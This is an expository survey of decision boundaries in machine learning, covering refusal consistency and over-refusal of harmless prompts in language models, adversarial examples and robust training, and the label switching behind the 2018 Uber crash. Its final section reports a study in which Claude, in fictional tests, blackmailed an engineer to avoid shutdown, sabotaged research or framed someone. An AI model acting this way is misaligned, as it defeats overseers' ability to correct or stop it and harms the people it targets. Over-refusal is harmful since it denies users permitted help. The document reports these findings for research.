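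Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning tests raggedness more directly. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) made about 10,000 harmless prompts by rewriting 2,000 originals in several ways. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They calculated a confusion score from differences in token embeddings, next-token probabilities and the predictability of the text. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

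Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the harmless prompts, 4.65 and 4.66 per cent, but their confusion rates were 40.88 and 0.40 per cent. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.15 per cent and had a confusion rate of 29.70 per cent. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the number of refusals is not a measure of their consistency.

The conclusion is plausible, but the confusion rate exaggerates the difference between Mistral and Qwen. Their average scores were much closer, at 0.737 and 0.670. The cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average, so many of Mistral's refusals cross it, while almost none of Qwen's do. Sharp scoring rules raised the same problem in the dispute over emergent abilities.

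The score measures how differently a model processes a refused prompt and similar accepted ones, which need not be rewrites of the same original, so it also does not count how often a paraphrase flips a decision. The check that rewrites kept their original meaning was fairly loose, so some may have changed the request. The researchers report that refusals of low-risk paraphrases are more confused than refusals of risky-looking ones, but shared wording may explain this. When similar prompts shared little wording, the confusion rates were almost identical, at 27.8 per cent for high risk and 27.3 per cent for low risk, though each figure is based on fewer than 20 refusals.

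### Did any study vary harm in small steps?

These experiments compared harmful requests with harmless ones, repeated the same request, or changed its wording. None used a continuum of harm. To draw an identification curve for refusal, researchers would need requests that become more harmful in small, even steps while topic, length and style stay the same.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The requests covered ten topics, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. On average, the models refused 0.3 per cent of requests at level 3 (borderline) and 57 per cent at level 4 (likely harmful).

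The steepness of this curve is hard to interpret, because each level contains different requests and nobody measured the distance between levels. The average of 57 per cent at level 4 could also mean that models always refuse some requests and never refuse others. Gondil argues that refusals do divide this sharply, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. However, the gap is largely due to testing only three wordings of each request, which normally limits a model's refusal rate for a request to 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

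The d′ values in this experiment measure how well a model predicts its own refusals. A hit is a correctly predicted refusal, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen. Overall d′ ranged from 2.4 to 3.5, but it fell to between 0.5 and 2.1 for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Some of the fall is unavoidable because inconsistent decisions are harder for anyone to predict.

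The results also show why accuracy alone can mislead. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, but only 80.0 per cent of its predictions were correct because it predicted refusal far too readily. GPT-5.2 was right 88.9 per cent of the time despite a lower d′ of 2.40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7 per cent of the time, and 98.3 per cent when it reported the highest confidence. Gondil suggests having a person review the less confident cases.

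Other studies made stepwise changes to something other than the harmfulness of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes rewriting phrases associated with refusals at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer from documents with increasingly serious flaws. The refusal rate rose most between low and medium severity, by an average of 47 percentage points. These refusals are responses to inadequate evidence rather than to harmful requests.

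The best graded scale concerns a different decision, whether to act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, described a physical situation and a tool and asked whether using the tool was wise. If v is the distance of the situation from normal and t is the change that the tool makes, the evidence for acting is

ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

For example, a very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier has t = 2, so the humidifier brings the room to normal and ΔU is 2. In a dangerously wet room, with v = 3, the same humidifier makes the room worse and ΔU is −2. The correct answer is "yes" whenever ΔU is above 0. The slope of the curve showing the proportion of "yes" answers measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses one half measures the criterion.

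In 19 of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion, the curve jumped clearly between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model answered "yes" reliably more often at 3 than at 1. This resembles the naming half of categorical perception, but Dong and colleagues did not test discrimination or measure distances between hidden states. The questions conveyed amounts only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously" and through the choice of tool, so the models may have failed to detect the finer steps, rather than detecting them and answering the same way.

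Part of the criterion may be a preference for the word "no". To check, Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. A model that is reluctant to act should still lean against using the tool under this wording, but one that only prefers "no" should lean towards using it. In four of the 16 models tested, the preference for "no" explained most of the apparent caution. Research on refusal has the same problem whenever it relies on a model's yes-or-no judgement of a request.

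### Training on both sides of the boundary

System prompts and images mainly move the criterion for refusal, but training can also change how well a model separates harmful requests from safe ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while answering ordinary questions about politics. Training on harmful requests alone raised refusals of such requests from 9.47 to 84.75 per cent in one version, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts in a general test from 2 to 74 per cent.

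The researchers therefore generated pairs of requests on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Adding the harmless sides of these pairs to the training data had the following effect on 1,539 pairs that they had kept for testing:

| Training data | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless sides | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
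| With harmless sides | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.89 | 0.29 |

The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates. If only the readiness to refuse had changed, d′ would have stayed at 1.84, and a model that refused only 4.16 per cent of the harmless requests would have refused about 54 per cent of the harmful ones. The trained model refused 87.72 per cent, so it separated harmful from harmless requests much better, although it also became less ready to refuse.

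The source of the harmless answers also seems to matter. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside source with ones written by the target model and approved by a checking model, false refusals on the general test fell from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent. This changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so the experiment cannot determine which helped. The main results also come from one topic and one model. Each pair has only two points, so the pairs measure how well the model separates the two sides, but not how steep or ragged the boundary is.

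### A firm threshold or graded answers

López-Ávila and colleagues describe the ideal policy as a step, where the model refuses every request in a defined set and answers all others. A trained model's probability of refusal changes more smoothly. With a step policy, two people who make the same request get the same treatment, an operator can state the rule in advance, and testers need fewer samples. In Larsen's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority decision 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

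A mathematical argument also supports a firm threshold when a model can only answer or refuse. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that refusing a harmless request carries a loss of 1 and answering a harmful one a loss of 100. The expected loss is 1 − p for refusing and 100p for answering, so refusing is better when p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. On either side of this threshold, choosing at random increases the expected loss, so refusing a doubtful request half the time is not a moderate response.

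The case for graded answers rests on the model having more options than full help and refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth classify replies into six kinds, including asking what the user means and offering limited, safe help. Suppose limited help incurs a loss of 0.2 units if the request is harmless and 20 if it is harmful. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − p) + 20p, which is lower than that of both full help and refusal when p is between about 0.25 and 3.8 per cent. The best policy then has two thresholds instead of one, so the model's behaviour is more graded, though it can still choose firmly between responses.

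Refusals can vary in how helpful they are. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, argue that a blunt refusal may prevent harm and still fail someone in a crisis. For subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, they wrote a system prompt instructing the model to refuse kindly but clearly, suggest a brief step the person can take, point to a source of help and close supportively. The prompt raised Qwen 3.5 27B's average quality score from 72 to 92 out of 100. The scores came from a language model that the team had checked against two human raters, so they do not measure whether the replies help people in crisis.

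This approach keeps a firm threshold, because the reply still withholds the dangerous help. It also depends on recognising when support is appropriate. After fine-tuning on such replies, the model refused and recommended outside help almost every time, but its responses became less relevant. The behaviour generalised poorly beyond the subjects in the training data. Barmina and colleagues suggest using more varied examples so that models do not give the same formulaic reply everywhere.

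## Do sharp boundaries explain adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer, although people would still give the right one. In the best-known cases, noise too faint to see makes a model confidently misname a photograph. A small change can cause such an error only if the input is already close to a category boundary. Sharpness affects how abruptly the answer changes at the boundary but doesn't determine how close the boundary is, so even a gradual boundary can be close enough for a small change to cross.

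### Distance and steepness

An input's margin is its distance from the nearest point of the decision boundary. It is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies a list of inputs x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and gives the first answer if the total is above 0:

margin = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. Moving the input one unit straight towards the boundary changes the score by ‖w‖, so dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the input's distance from the boundary.

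If we multiply w and b by the same number k, the score and ‖w‖ both grow k times, so the margin stays the same. For example, if the score and ‖w‖ are both 1, the margin is 1 and the readout gives the first answer a probability of 0.73. With k = 5, the probability rises to 0.993 and the identification curve becomes five times as steep, but the same change to the input still flips the answer. Steepness alone therefore cannot explain why a model is fragile.

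### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that fragility comes from having many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier takes pictures with 10,000 pixel values, and each of its weights is 0.01 or −0.01. Its weight vector w has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so a picture with a score of 1 has a margin of 1.

Lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 reduces the score by 0.0001 per pixel. Across all 10,000 pixels, this reduces the score by 1, which brings the picture to the boundary, and any further change in the same direction takes it across. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. The first change has a hundred times the typical effect of the second,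 although both are the same size. A model can therefore cope with a lot of random noise and still fail when the noise is chosen to lower the score. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this comparison to curved boundaries, where the relation between random and worst-case changes depends on how sharply the boundary bends.

The example also shows that a continuum between two pictures can make the boundary seem farther away than it is. Suppose a second picture differs from the first by 0.3 at every pixel and has a score of −1. The two pictures are 30 units apart, so a series of eleven evenly spaced pictures from one to the other has steps of 3 units. The answer changes halfway, 15 units from the first picture. An experimenter who looked only at this series would conclude that the boundary was far away, although it is 1 unit away in another direction.

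Even a perfectly measured identification curve contains no information about directions other than the one it was measured along. Suppose the first of two inputs, x₁, varies between the categories and the second, x₂, is always 0 in the data. A classifier that uses the score x₁ and one that uses x₁ + 10x₂ give the same answers with the same probabilities on all the data. But the data point at x₁ = 1 is a distance of 1 from the first classifier's boundary and 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the boundaries of real networks are tilted in roughly this way and therefore lie close to the data.

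A small margin is sometimes correct, since some pictures really are close to belonging to another category. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that for linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist if an input lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. They can also exist when the input is no further from the true boundary, if the angle between the two boundaries is large.

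Deep networks are not linear, however. Goodfellow's account assumes that an ordinary image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear piece of a network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This refutes the assumption but not the arithmetic, because small changes can add up across many linear pieces as well as within one.

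### What stretching and compression could add

The case for blaming sharp boundaries is stronger in the layers before the readout. Successive layers stretch hidden states apart near a boundary, which may magnify irrelevant differences along with relevant ones. Within a category, compression may stop the network from responding to a change that people would notice.

But the same compression should protect most inputs, at least along the continuum. Suppose a layer turns the position x into h = tanh(5x), which is steep around 0 and nearly flat further out, and the boundary is at 0. Moving x from 0.05 to −0.05 changes h by 0.49, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.4 changes h by only 0.02. An input at 0.5 is still 0.5 from the boundary after the stretching. Warping would make a network more fragile only if it came with a boundary that is closer in some other direction, or with the loss of something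 that the answer should depend on.

### Curved boundaries and adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, looked at the space around individual images. They studied how a network's error rises as the image changes. If the error rises at a steady rate, one can predict from its slope how far away the boundary is. If the slope itself increases along the way, the error reaches the point where the answer changes sooner. When the error is steepest and most curved in the same direction, the smallest change that flips the answer has length

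r = (g/ν) [√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1]

Here g is the slope of the error at the image, c is how much the error must rise before the answer changes, and ν is the curvature. When g and c are both 1, r is close to 1 for ν near 0, 0.5 for ν = 4, and 0.2 for ν = 40.

They then measured what adversarial training does to this curvature. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change δ to each training image that raises the network's error most, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image:

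minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ)

L is the error, y is the correct label, and the maximum is taken over every δ within a set limit, usually on how much each pixel can change on a scale from 0 to 255.

The researchers took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained it further on adversarial images. In flat slices through the input space, the boundary moved away from the images and became straighter, and the curvature of the error fell sharply. Accuracy under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 rose from 0.2 to 56.9 per cent. The original network was still right 38.0 per cent of the time under a simple one-step attack, so a weak test would have badly overstated its robustness.

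To find out whether the lower curvature was a cause or a side effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained another network with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. It was 36.3 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training and 0.0 per cent for normal training. This is good evidence that curvature around the training images matters. It is weaker evidence about boundaries, because the penalty applies to the curvature of the error, which can change without the boundary moving. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, for example, has this effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that forcing the slope to be small can make adversarial changes harder to find while leaving the network just as vulnerable to them.

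Later work treated flatness as a general sign of robustness. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* reports that flatness also appears in robust models trained by other methods, including randomised smoothing, which averages a model's decisions over many noisy copies of an input.

### Thick boundaries and mixup

Boundary thickness is the idea closest to a "sharp boundary" in the everyday sense. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a measure of robustness. On a line from an image to an adversarial version of it, thickness is the length of the stretch where the original category's probability exceeds the other category's by between 0 and 0.75. A boundary is thin when the probabilities change over a short distance.

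For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary thickness is 1.95/‖w‖. Multiplying the weights w and bias b by 10 makes the boundary ten times thinner but leaves the margin unchanged. Thickness depends on both the geometry of the boundary and the steepness of the readout, so a link between thickness and robustness does not by itself show that steepness reduces robustness.

Yang and colleagues trained networks adversarially with five ways of limiting overfitting, such as stopping early or hiding part of each image. All five thickened the boundary, and networks with thicker boundaries lost less of their robustness when they moved from training images to new ones. The average margin, estimated in the direction of an attack, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. But the exact margin is impractical to calculate in a deep network, and a more accurate estimate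 might have distinguished them.

A more direct test uses mixup, a training method that thickens boundaries. It blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. A mixture of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". This trains the network to change its probabilities evenly between any two images, instead of producing an abrupt identification curve. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two categories, a network that did this perfectly would have the thickest possible boundary in a worst-case sense.

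They also tested noisy mixup, a variant that adds a category for pure noise and blends some images with noise. The table combines their results with those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Both groups tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 8.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% |
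| Mixup | 96.0% | 2.0% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 11.7% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |

The settings were not identical, so small differences between the results mean little. Mixup makes the change between natural images gradual but gives almost no protection against adversarial examples. Adversarial training works much better because it searches for directions in which a small change crosses a boundary, which blends of natural images miss. Mixup does help with changes that aren't designed to fool the network. On images with blur, noise or simulated bad weather, networks trained with mixup were 78.5 per cent accurate, and those trained with noisy mixup were 83.6 per cent accurate.

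### Real features that people do not use

All these explanations treat the nearby boundary as a defect of the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that networks are sensitive to patterns that really do predict the category but that people do not use. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. Because training rewards only accuracy, it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" just as well.

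The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used images whose labels looked wrong, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". For each training image, the researchers picked a new category at random, changed the image slightly so that a normal network put it in that category, and gave it the new label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent. In a harder version, they chose the new label by a fixed rule, so a network that learned only from what a person could see would consistently get the test photographs wrong. The network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time.

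If the small changes had exploited only quirks of the first network's boundary, a second network could not have learned anything true about cats from them. The result also explains why an adversarial image made for one network is often misclassified by others, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. On this account, the margin is small because of the features the network has learned, regardless of how sharp its boundaries are.

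Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks whose boundaries differed in thickness. The thicker the boundary of the network used to make the images, the less a new network could learn from them. The researchers conclude that thick boundaries reduce reliance on non-robust features. If so, the two accounts are partly compatible.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there could be other causes. Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial images that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of adversarial image are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the copies' average output. If it did, the alteration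 to the image had probably affected a feature that all the networks use. If it did not, they called the image an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a blind spot of one network.

The mix depended on the size of the change allowed. The table gives results for a normal CIFAR-10 network and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps a network's error low even when its weights shift slightly. An image counts as a bug here if it moved the copies less than a tenth as far as a real change of category would.

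| Largest change per pixel | Bugs among successful attacks, normal training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore dominate only among the smallest changes, and they occupy narrow regions of the input space. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured such images, as they had the training images, about 86 per cent returned to their original category. Ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label 95 per cent of the time.

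This is the best evidence that sharpness causes some adversarial examples. Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs and raised accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 1. But it did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the shared features, while adversarial training made it about four times as large. When each pixel could change by up to 5, the normal and sharpness-aware networks were both right only 0.7 per cent of the time. Also, the sharpness here is that of small pockets around single images, which are more like the ragged boundaries of language models than the clean step in an identification curve.

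### Changes that models ignore

Compression within a category suggests the opposite failure, in which a network keeps its answer when it should change it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final hidden state keeps all the information in the image, but the readout uses only 1,000 of its numbers, one logit per category. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but gave exactly the same probabilities as the first for every category. They found the same weakness in a standard network by gradually adjusting images until their logits matched those of a different image.

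"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' insensitivity to meaningful changes in the input partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the category but not for using the rest. In the reversible network, the final state still contained the ignored detail, so compression had not destroyed it, but the logits did not depend on it.

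Training a network to resist small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the true category. If a change of 8 per pixel is enough to turn a particular 3 into a 5, a network trained to ignore every change of that size will get the 5 wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that altered the true category.

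Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested which differences a model ignores at each layer. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a perceiver. The researchers adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same hidden state at a chosen layer as a natural image or a spoken word, then asked people to name the result. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from the last layers mostly looked or sounded like noise, and people named them at close to chance level. The model still classified them correctly.

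The mismatch was just as clear in networks trained without labels, so it cannot come only from learning named categories. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. Among 25 adversarially trained image models, however, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Other models also tended not to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network.

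### Robust models in 2026

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with normally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.6 per cent accurate on ordinary images and 75.28 per cent accurate under a standard set of attacks that change each pixel by up to 8. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, 30 robust models average 73.1 per cent on ordinary images and 46.7 per cent under attacks half that size. On ordinary images, these models are 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the same architectures trained normally.

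Robust models also do not divide images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 images, each generated to make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers disagree about which of two categories it belonged to. Sixty people chose between the same two categories. Each classifier agreed with them on between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the images made to target it. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched the person's choice on every image. But one classifier could have done much better than the others, and none did. In simulations, a model with human-like boundaries would have agreed with people about 86 per cent of the time.

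A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. More robust models did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training sets a model's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each training image, and does not directly control where the boundary runs beyond it.

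Models that accept both pictures and text inherit the problem from their image encoder, the part that processes the picture. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary encoder scored near zero under strong attacks. Replacing the encoder with one trained adversarially on a very large set of images and captions gave much better results than earlier robust encoders, including an average gain of 11.7 per cent in accuracy on questions about images. Adversarially training the whole model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary encoder, it made the model worse on both normal and attacked images.

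Malik and colleagues also found that randomly transforming the image before it reached the model made ordinary models about as resistant to attack as robust ones, provided that the attacker did not know about the transformations. Resistance to artificial noise does not guarantee resistance to difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia and MaungMaung (2026) tested image-and-text models on unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and on pictures containing misleading words. They report that adversarially trained models can do worse on such images than the original models.

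## When a category boundary causes a failure outside training conditions

Models also fail when inputs differ from the training data, even if nobody has altered those inputs to fool them. Categories can contribute to these failures in three ways. A boundary may be in the wrong place because the model learned a cue that stops working outside training. A model may have no category for a new case and assign it to an existing one. Or a later component may change its behaviour abruptly whenever the label changes, even if the labels are reasonable guesses. A fatal road accident illustrates this last fault, which engineers can repair without retraining the classifier.

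### Label changes before the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from a research division of Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each label the software gave the woman.

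The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned to that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

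| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
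| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it used the goal associated with that label to predict her path, and wrongly predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

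The delay mattered because the software limited how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³). Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The car was still going 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

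Keeping the past positions would have removed the jump in the prediction. Suppose the software measures a person's distance from the car's lane every half second and gets 6.0, 5.3, 4.6 and 3.9 metres, while the label changes from vehicle to other, back to vehicle and then to bicycle. If the software discards the earlier positions at every change, it never has two positions from which to calculate a speed. If it keeps them, it calculates a steady 1.4 metres per second and predicts that the person will reach the lane 2.8 seconds after the last measurement, whatever the label.

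The software could also keep the probability of every label instead of only the most probable one. The chance that the object will enter the car's lane is then a weighted average:

P(enters lane) = Σ P(label) × P(enters lane | label, past positions)

Suppose the chance of entering the lane is 0.1 for a vehicle, 0.3 for a bicycle and 0.8 for a pedestrian. At one moment the classifier gives these labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and at the next 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Software that uses only the top label triples its estimate, from 0.1 to 0.3. An average weighted by the label probabilities rises only from 0.345 to 0.355, and it is higher than the top-label estimate both times because it includes the possibility that the object is a pedestrian. But the average is accurate only if the prediction for each label is, and Uber's original design did not assign the goal of crossing the road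 to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included several improvements, so we can't tell from the simulation how much keeping past positions helped.

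The label changes were only part of what went wrong. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

This sequence could have happened without a sharp boundary inside the classifier. A label that alternates several times in about a second suggests an object near a boundary, where small changes in the sensor data can change the top label whether the probabilities change steeply or gently. The abrupt change that spoiled the prediction came from the rule for what to do after each label change.

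### The wrong cue and the missing category

A common cause of a misplaced boundary is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues demonstrated this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Shape and texture nearly always agree in such photographs, so training did little to favour shape over texture.

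The researchers then trained a network of the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture a poor cue. This network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The experiment tests which cue the boundary follows, not how sharp the boundary is, since a network can follow the wrong cue with either a gentle or a steep identification curve.

Language models also take shortcuts. Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found that shared digits misled a Llama model when it compared numbers, and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model relied on which number or unit was larger when it compared quantities. Both shortcuts give the right answer on many easy questions, so a test made up of such questions would not reveal them.

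A missing category is a different problem, because every available answer is wrong. The usual readout depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and so do logits of −8, −10 and −10, although the second set may come from an object that fits every category badly. If the object belongs to none of the three categories, moving the boundaries between them cannot produce a correct answer.

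Adding a category for unknown objects helps only if the rest of the system treats those objects cautiously. Uber's software had such a category but assumed that anything in it was standing still, which is dangerous when the object is beside a traffic lane.

### Three tests for a causal claim

In the Uber case, investigators could find the faulty rule in the software's design. Nobody wrote down the rules inside a trained network, so showing that an internal boundary caused a failure requires experiments.

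One requirement for identifying a boundary is a series of contexts that changes in small steps from the training conditions to the conditions where the model fails. If the model's behaviour switches at one point along the series, a boundary is plausible. If it gets steadily worse, the model may just be less reliable the further a context is from its training examples.

The hidden states should also jump where the behaviour switches, because a readout can produce a switch from evenly spaced hidden states. Even then, the jump might not affect the behaviour, just as the strongly warped layers in Cacioli's Llama model had little effect on its answers.

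The remaining test is to move the boundary and check whether the behaviour switch moves with it. Suppose that, in a series of ten contexts, the hidden states jump and the behaviour switches between the fifth and the sixth. The experimenter adds a vector to the hidden states, which moves the jump to between the seventh and the eighth. If the boundary causes the behaviour, the switch should move there too. If the switch stays where it was, something else controls it.

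The texture experiment meets only a small part of this standard. Retraining changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that the training images caused the reliance on texture. But it changed the whole network, and the comparison did not locate a jump in the hidden states.

### Good conduct that stays in its training context

Developers train language models to answer correctly and to behave well, and whether a model behaves well can also depend on the context. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their tests gave a model a goal in a fictional situation and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

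They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and averaged its rate of misconduct over the three tests:

| Added training examples | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Model resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Model resists them and reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Model advises people who face dilemmas | about 1% |
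| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Training on situations like those in the tests therefore worked well on the tests, at least when the examples included good reasons. But it did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Examples of the model advising people facing dilemmas were much less like the tests, because the model only gave its opinion to someone else who had to act. Training on these examples achieved the same test result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the audits.

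The comparison changed the quality of the answers as well as the situations, so the apparent boundary around the training situations may have another explanation. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, misconduct was almost as high as before training. Advice may have carried over better because its answers explained the principles more clearly.

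Two other results show that behaviour depended on details that should not matter. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on harmful chat requests reduced misconduct in the tests faster when some prompts had more varied instructions and listed software tools the model never needed. The tests required tool use, while nearly all the earlier safety training had been plain conversations.

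Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training left a gap and that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They suggest it may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction might. The model would then have been missing a category for this new kind of task. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs supports this explanation, since it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

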